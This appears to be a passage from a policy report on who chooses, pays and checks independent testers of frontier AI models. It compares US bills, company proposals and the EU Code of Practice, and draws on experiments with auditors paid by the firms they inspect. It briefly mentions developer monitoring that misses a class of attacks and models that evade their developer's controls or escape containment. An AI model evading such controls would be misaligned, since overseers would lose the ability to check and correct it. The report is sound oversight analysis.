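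The bill would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess them continuously. The IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough and whether the company followed its own rules. This improves on the Illinois audit, but the standard is loose because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could easily disagree about that, and a developer could look for one that rated the benefits more highly.

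IVOs would have a right to see unredacted records, examine systems and talk to staff, and they would have to disclose any serious limits on their access. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the final text before officials saw it, though it could still discuss a draft with the IVO. Officials could also get the supporting material and ask for a review of any redaction in the public version that seemed too broad. The bill gives IVOs no right to request such a review.

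One provision would give IVOs a reason to report weaknesses. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. For example, an IVO could lose its business if it noticed that a developer's monitoring missed a whole class of attacks, left this out to please its client, and the failure later became public. The bill weakens this deterrent by also making IVOs immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed.

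The developer would still choose and pay its IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says each of the largest developers would retain a licensed IVO "of its choice". Licensing would remove the worst candidates, but a developer could still pick the most accommodating of the rest.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so an ordinary bad report wouldn't delay a release. An IVO would have to refer such a risk within 72 hours of identifying it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and the final order would need a written finding. The developer could challenge it in court. No other federal power could restrict a model on these grounds. This process would be much more orderly than the one in June, when a letter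 took Anthropic's models offline.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area, and Trahan's office names the Illinois audit law among its targets. Officials could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring developers under the law, but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

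Some proposals would use government testers instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before release. Developers would no longer choose their tester, but the tester would answer to the administration.

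### Taking away the choice of tester

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to keep using private testers without letting developers hire them. All four work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger market for it. However, they would accept much stricter conditions than most testers work under now.

Under the proposal, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. This is modeled on the American board that oversees company auditors, which is funded by a levy on listed companies. When a model needed an assessment, qualified IVOs would submit plans describing what they would test, how they would test it, and what evidence they needed. A committee with no company members would choose among them, weighing competence, conflicts of interest and the quality of earlier work before price. The developer could object to a tester with a documented conflict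 or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't propose a replacement it preferred.

The fund would pay in stages, for example when the tester had collected its data and when it delivered the report. A tester would earn the same whether it cleared the model or found ten serious flaws. This would largely remove the commercial reason to please the developer. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the same idea by paying pollution auditors centrally.

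Payment reform doesn't help a tester who can't see the evidence, so the plan also includes an arbitrator. If a tester asked for an internal model's logs and the developer offered a two-page summary, the developer would have to explain its objection, and the arbitrator would decide whether the summary was good enough. The decision would bind both sides. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act provides a neutral body to settle such a dispute during the assessment.

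If the logs didn't exist, or the developer still refused to hand them over, the tester could report "insufficient evidence" for a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, so that developers can't pass by withholding information. This is a good idea, but it deters withholding only if the law treats missing evidence about as severely as a bad result, for instance by delaying the release in both cases. Otherwise, a developer whose logs would reveal a serious failure would much rather withhold them and have the tester report insufficient evidence.

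Under the plan, the company and the body that oversees IVOs would receive the full report, and regulators and courts would get it where necessary. Everyone else would get a standard statement of what the tester had examined, the overall result and its limits. This would protect secrets, and testers would find it harder than they do now to hide a softened finding from the overseer. But outsiders would see much less of the reasoning than METR publishes, and would have to trust the overseer to notice any softened findings.

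### Cost, expertise and control of the licence

Cost is a weak objection to testing the largest companies. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Two thorough assessments a year for each, at Brundage and colleagues' figure of $1 million per assessment, would cost $10 million in total. That is trivial next to the $10 billion that a single company must have spent on AI over three years to fall within the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Continuous assessment could easily cost several times as much and still be affordable.

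The total cost of testing would rise quickly under the wider scheme that Kalkar and colleagues want, which also covers organisations that use AI, such as a company selling a tutoring program built on someone else's model. They would limit compulsory assessment to risky uses, but there are far more risky uses than frontier developers. A large fee would be a serious burden for many of the companies using AI in these ways.

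The small pool of experts is a more serious problem, and Kalkar and colleagues write that there are no agreed criteria yet for certifying them. The careers of people who write about AI law show how closely connected the field is. Of the contributors to Ziosi's report on California, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that handles emergencies.

Government testers recruit from the same pool of experts. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff but only a little over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit is slightly larger than METR's whole workforce, yet the Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts can help, but if many of them have worked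 with developers, the Office will have to choose between experts with more experience and experts with fewer ties to developers.

A central committee can't do much about a shortage of independent testers. If only four organisations can test a model for hacking ability and two have recently worked for its developer, the committee can choose only between the other two. Developers release models about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so an assessment every six months would come after roughly three releases and an annual audit after six. Testing each release separately would need many more people.

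The hardest objection is that someone has to control the licences. Testers that no longer depend on developers for business may worry about losing their licences instead, and companies and politicians would both know whom to pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, that power would belong to an under secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary, whose department already runs the centre that stopped publishing. The bill requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, but it has no equivalent check on their independence from the administration.

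Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, and they would separate its work from that of the fund, the arbitrator and the standard setters. A developer would then have to win over several organisations instead of one. But most of these organisations don't exist yet, and each would need people who understand frontier models. California's scheme has a similar difficulty. Its working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work and may be happy to expose a rival's bad practices, but they all have an interest in standards that their own employers can meet.

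The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few frontier developers, a government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster than a new private industry could. That would remove the need for the licences, but the assessments would depend on how well the government funded its testers. The institute was commenting on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. Under a rule like that, a developer could reduce scrutiny by persuading Congress to keep the testers' budget small, without having to influence any findings.

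## Lobbying over AI testing rules

If compulsory testing shifts capture from the test findings to the testing rules, we would expect developers to lobby over who may act as a tester and what can follow from a bad result. A leak in October 2026 showed Anthropic doing this. The company had drafted its own federal AI safety bill and was quietly pitching it to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). This is the best-documented case so far, largely because Politico obtained and published the text.

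### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make outside testing compulsory. Testers would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a developer could pay its testers as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A tester who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours.

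Under Anthropic's draft bill, testers could certify their own fitness for the work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft sets no standards for testers and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for testers or for what counts as a safe model. The FRONTIER Act would at least require testers to be licensed.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any tester's findings, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the tester. According to TechSpot's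 *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal department, agency or office could suspend the model.

Suppose a tester concludes that a model would help a trained biologist make a dangerous pathogen, but that the work would take a year. Far more than 50 people could die, yet the developer could argue that the risk isn't imminent. If the court agreed, the bill would give it no grounds for a ban, however strong the tester's evidence was.

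The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. It would probably end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Safety advocates objected most to the choice of testers and the role of the court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Bolton and colleagues modelled this shopping problem for credit ratings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Because the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make blocking orders harder to get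 than they are now.

Hashim shares these objections but says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. A company that wanted only to weaken the existing bill would have had little reason to add these provisions.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The framework, published in June (Anthropic 2026), only partly supports that claim. It recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk and lists court enforcement among several possible checks on the government. It also calls for published standards for testers and suggests exploring licences, but the October draft has neither. The framework warns that companies may shop for the most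 generous tester, and suggests that government agencies could prevent this by rating testers and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers.

The two documents also differ on state laws. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding them unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. A bill that lets testers certify themselves seems unlikely to meet that standard.

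Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the fullest defence in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework could look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few congressional offices, and that it left out some of what the company wants in law. The harm thresholds came directly from California law. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody uses it when it is needed.

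Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse, since a letter from the Commerce Department took two of its models offline in June. The defence of the thresholds is weaker. California uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, and requires those risks to be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to limit what the government may do, and requires the risk to be imminent. It is reasonable to set a higher bar for a ban than for a disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk. The bigger difference is that under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could suspend a model and the developer could then challenge the order, whereas under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to win in court first.

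Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also notes that a tester picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If that tester missed or understated a danger, Commerce would have little other evidence to show a judge.

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive and that Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws. The revision would clarify that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for testers and rules on a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino offered only to discuss the thresholds and the court test further.

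This is an attempt to shape the rules, but it isn't capture, at least by Wei and colleagues' definition, because the draft hasn't become law and so hasn't harmed anyone. It is still good evidence that compulsion gives developers a reason to want weak rules. In the same month, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes from inside the company. A company can be generous in a contract that it can decline to renew, but it has to be more careful with a statute that will bind it under every future administration, including hostile ones. That caution can weaken the law even if it isn't cynical.

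The leak also makes Anthropic look worse than rivals whose private drafts, if they exist, nobody has published.

### OpenAI accepts testing but not a veto

OpenAI's public proposals changed a great deal in fifteen months. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, the company proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would give the federal government access to their models in return for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

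The proposal is a clear example of lobbying for a voluntary arrangement. It would have used voluntary federal testing as a reason to remove binding state rules, including any that might have required testing. The federal tester would have had no legal right to access the next model, and no state could have granted that right.

By June 2026 OpenAI had accepted compulsory testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. Congress would override state laws on the same risks, as in the 2025 proposal.

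If the law set a 30-day deadline and CAISI needed all 30 days to evaluate each model, one at a time, two of three models submitted in the same week could go on sale unevaluated. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws years before the federal methods and auditors meant to replace them exist.

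Khan's most important point is that developers could influence the tests themselves. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers and others on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Developers would also supply the measurements. A company that persuaded CAISI to measure only fully automated research, for example, could record no progress while its staff worked twice as fast with AI help. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's own report in May. This kind of influence would be very hard to spot because it could occur even with a strict statute and honest testers.

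Some industry help is unavoidable because developers employ most of the people who know how to test AI systems. Khan proposes publishing the testing methods and having outsiders validate them. Developers could correct technical mistakes, but the public body would decide the final version.

Some of OpenAI's advice would also make testers more independent. It wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly, and it would require developers to publish the centre's findings with their response. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI also wanted a civilian centre to evaluate risks, while the White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of this. OpenAI may simply prefer a tester it already knows, but a civilian centre should be able to publish its findings more easily than an intelligence agency could.

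The table sets these proposals beside the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who tests | What can follow from a bad result | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | The federal government, if the developer volunteers | No power to block | Participants get relief from rules on frontier-model security |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI before release, and private auditors every year | CAISI recommends changes but can't block | Overridden on the same risks |
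| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Qualified testers, possibly licensed or randomly assigned | Several options, up to restrictions on a model already in use | Overridden only by a rigorous federal law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed testers whom the developer chooses | Commerce can suspend a model for an imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden on developers' duties in this area |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Self-certified testers | A court can block a model if Commerce proves its case | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

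Both companies' final positions were stronger than the weakest one available. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that couldn't block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework that would let a government block one. By October, Anthropic had made blocking much harder in its own draft, but still allowed it.

### The White House Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, while Congress was at an impasse over legislation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits, internal controls to monitor what models can do, and a board-level committee to review progress reports on the controls. Trump called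 the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The same agreement probably appears elsewhere as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord that Anthropic had signed by mid-October matches in date and contents, but no official statement confirms that the two names refer to the same agreement.

It is hard to tell whether the companies made the commitment to head off a law, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model of early self-regulation. Duball calls the pact a stopgap and reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. If he was going to resist a law anyway, the companies had less reason to make a promise to prevent one, and some may have signed mainly because refusing a White House invitation would have hurt them.

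There are also respectable arguments for the agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as "a start". Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Because the promise was public, journalists could hold companies to it within weeks, well before the first audits in Illinois. For a tester, though, the agreement's value depends on the contract that follows. A developer can keep a promise of independent audits while choosing an auditor it likes and setting terms that let it remove most of the evidence.

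### The EU's Code of Practice

In Europe, developers could lobby over testing even after a binding law had passed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains in more detail how to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants.

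Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the drafting process favoured developers. The largest companies had dedicated workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had far fewer chances to make their case. This is evidence that developers had better access, but they would also have to carry out the tests, so the drafters had some reason to listen to them at length.

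The provisions on outside testing became narrower in one respect. The March 2025 draft would have required developers to obtain independent assessments of a model's systemic risks before release, including tests of the model, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. The final Code requires independent tests of the model but not an independent assessment of the overall risk. A developer can skip the tests if the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or if an early search for a qualified tester, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, fails. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

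A developer could abuse this exception by offering a low fee and an impossibly short timetable, then going ahead when no suitable testers apply. The AI Office could object, but it would have to judge whether the developer had tried hard enough to find testers. Without the exception, though, a shortage of qualified testers could keep a safe model off the market.

The final Code protects testers better in other ways. After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside testers free access to their most capable versions. They may not retaliate legally or technically against testers who publish, provided the testers follow certain rules of conduct, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. Few voluntary contracts offer such firm protections. If developers did capture the Code, it still protects testers against threats to their access, which many testers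 would welcome.

Developers didn't all take the same position either. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it. Anthropic says it advocated for the Code and for the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The drafts show what changed but not who caused the changes, so the narrower wording on outside assessment could be a concession to lobbying, a response to the shortage of testers, or both.

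### Money, elections and quieter influence

AI companies' lobbying spending grew quickly even while federal testing was voluntary. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from roughly $700,000 to just over $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. These figures cover all the companies' federal lobbying, including on chip exports and copyright, so only an unknown fraction concerned testing.

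Campaign funding involves much larger sums. Leading the Future, a group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a national framework in place of differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future might therefore be spending money to defeat candidates whom Anthropic's donation helps support.

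The industry's groups spent money on the November midterm elections but did poorly, while pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Transformer also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although a bill would still need Trump's signature. But AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group could have done well simply by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

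Election results also don't show one of the main ways campaign money can work. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked with a $2 million advertising campaign may decide not to sponsor a testing bill. The industry would then have changed policy without defeating anyone, and the legislator would have no reason to mention the decision.

Wei and colleagues' interviews give some idea of these less visible channels. Nearly all the experts raised agenda-setting, and advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Ten covered academic capture, such as influence through research funding, and nine covered information management. The deference that officials may feel towards high-status people in the industry and influence through the media came up in seven interviews each.

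These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. None of the interviewees represented the companies, and the study appeared in 2024, before any of the proposals described here. Still, the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave Congress detailed plans when it had few settled ideas of its own, and each plan offered legislators a starting point that suited the company behind it in at least some respects.

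This kind of influence can be useful. A developer may know that a proposed test gives meaningless results, and a legislator who ignored that advice for fear of looking captured would write a worse law. Developers also do not always get what they ask for. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier developer. His proposals had met with "a chilly reception" outside the company.

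### More lobbying or a different target

Nobody has shown whether developers lobby more when testing becomes compulsory or only lobby about different things. OpenAI's proposals suggest that it changed what it lobbied for. In 2025 it wanted testing to stay voluntary, and in 2026 it accepted compulsory testing but wanted to keep control over releases. It asked for relief from state laws in both years.

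The spending figures can't settle the question. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying grew in 2025, when federal testing was voluntary, but states were considering binding rules and both companies were growing very fast. American disclosure reports also list the bills and issues a company lobbied on without dividing the money among them. If a company spent $3 million and listed ten bills, it could have spent $50,000 or $2 million on the one about testing.

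A better comparison would follow the same developers across several states, before and after a compulsory testing bill appeared in some of them. Researchers would need to know how much effort developers put into lobbying on each clause. They would also need to count both attempts to rewrite a bill and attempts to stop one, because otherwise a state where developers had quietly prevented any law would appear to have had no lobbying.

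The amount of lobbying may also depend on how often the rules are revised. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, criticised Anthropic's draft for creating a federal regime that couldn't evolve. Khan has the opposite worry about OpenAI's plan, because an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical expertise. Fixed rules would give developers fewer occasions to lobby, but would preserve whatever they had won at the start. Khan would require the agency to consult publicly and explain each change. Outsiders could then compare what developers asked for with what they got, which they can rarely do when a developer and a tester negotiate a private contract.

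## Experiments on inspectors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect

Illinois will make AI developers hire and pay their own auditors, and the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a similar rule for polluting factories in 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

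### Compulsory audits that nobody trusted

Gujarat's High Court set up the scheme because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a factory had to hire a certified audit firm, whose staff visited three times to measure pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The auditors reported to both the factory and the regulator. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

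The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings, which is worse than softening real ones. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and the industry cited this lack of follow-up when it asked the High Court to abolish the audits. The court refused, but the poor quality of the audits had helped the industry argue for abolishing them.

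### What the researchers changed

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting the factories choose. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places and with the same methods.

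In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements, without warning the auditors, at a sample of factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's readings under both systems.

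### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for airborne particles from a factory boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the limit, while the repeat measurements found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in the cluster below the limit, so the problem lay with the auditors' reports and not with the level of the limit. If factories had spent just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or if the industry had captured the standard and had it set at a level that factories already met, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

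| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting for all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit under the reformed system, so better auditors joining that system can't explain the result. All of these auditors were already certified, which suggests that licensing testers may not be enough to prevent false reports under AI laws.

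Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system increased the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they thought the original readings were genuine.

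The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Many factories were so far above it that they could cut their pollution a great deal and still break the law. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but the average was 191 at factories whose wastewater received no further treatment.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they risked the heaviest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest AI audits might also do little to change developers' behaviour if the penalty for a bad result is small.

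### What compulsion left unsolved

The experiment shows that compulsory audits can produce widespread false reports. The law required each factory to have an auditor, but an auditor who wanted work the next year had to please the factory. Audits were compulsory under both systems, so the experiment doesn't compare compulsory testing with voluntary testing.

Although the law required a report, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed none in each year of the experiment. Some had closed, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalty.

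Under the old system, about 44% of repeat readings were above the legal limit, but only about 16% of auditors' readings were, which suggests that auditors reported roughly 35% of violations. Under the reformed system, the same rough estimate is about 86%.

These figures can stand in for the share of findings that testers publish in the earlier invented AI example, where the public learned of 45% of serious problems under voluntary access. Under a law covering 60% of serious problems, the public would learn of 21% of all serious problems if testers were as unreliable as Gujarat's old auditors, and 52% if they were as reliable as the reformed ones. AI testers may behave quite differently, but the calculation shows how much the value of compulsory testing can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the testers.

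### Which change mattered most

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together. They added a bonus for accuracy a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported under the reformed system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

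There is weaker evidence that the checks mattered too. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that their work there could be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors get more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and skip the measurements. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still win auditors business, even when their work is checked. And randomly assigned auditors won't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost. A common fund for AI testers could therefore achieve less than hoped if nobody checked the testers' work.

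The reform was probably worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300. The estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leaves out part of the cost of reducing it. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator approved in 2012 the random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks by academics, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so regulators can't pick a friendly one for a factory they favour.

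India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear about who chooses and pays. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will get their assignments at random. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to future government guidelines. The rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit. India's government left payment undecided despite good evidence from one of its own states.

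### Who hires the auditor in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can more easily isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. Giving investors this power significantly reduced how often auditors violated their independence and seemed to increase the overall value the markets created.

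Investors have a reason to want accurate reports because their own money is at stake. The public has a similar interest in AI testing but can't hire a tester directly, so a government or an independent body would have to do it. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, studied an arrangement closer to this one. In their experimental markets, audit quality rose when an independent third party hired the auditors and the auditors knew they were working on investors' behalf. It rose even though the third party chose auditors at random, and it rose further when the third party considered their past accuracy.

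*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors in which independence also improved when a regulator chose the auditor. Together these experiments support taking the choice away from the inspected firm. But in a laboratory market, the experimenter knows the right answer and so can easily measure accuracy, and the participants don't have careers or friendships at stake.

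### Bias without bad intentions

An auditor can also lean towards a client while trying to be fair. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from a large American accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

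Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). Their own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reasons to be unusually careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction.

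In another experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people to act as buyers and sellers of a fictional company, or as advisers to one side. After advising their clients, the advisers estimated what the company was worth. Only the experimenters would see these estimates, and an adviser earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. The average effects they reported on their valuations add up to about $1 million, while the two groups' average valuations differed by nearly $8 million.

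Advisers' private estimates did not clearly differ according to whether they received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the hope of future business. A third experiment, with another 112 people, gave every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The gap between the two sides was still about $5 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but that could have been chance. Each version of the second and third experiments had only about 19 advisers, too few to rule out an effect of pay or familiarity with the client.

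These experiments suggest that paying AI testers from a central fund won't remove all their bias. But the advisers in the experiments had first taken a client's side and then tried to be neutral, and most AI testers don't have to make that switch. The results are more worrying for testers who also help a developer improve its models, as Goodfire's staff will at OpenAI.

In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors' reports changed a great deal when their incentives changed. One likely reason is that a pollution reading leaves little room for unconscious bias, whereas Moore and colleagues deliberately chose accounting cases that called for judgement.

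### How much carries over to AI

Some AI findings, such as a working attack on a model, are almost as easy to check as a pollution reading. A report of no problems is much harder to check. If a second team finds an attack that the first team did not report, the first team may have hidden it, or may just have been less skilled or less lucky.

Broader conclusions, such as that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, are even harder to check because they depend on many separate judgements about the model's abilities, its safeguards and how people will use it. Two honest teams could examine the same evidence and disagree, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either had softened its findings.

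Detecting lenient testers this way also requires many tests. The Gujarat researchers had more than 1,100 pairs of readings. If five frontier developers each had two thorough assessments a year, repeating 20% of them would produce only two comparisons a year, so it could take many years to tell whether a particular tester was lenient. Few organisations could carry out the repeat assessments.

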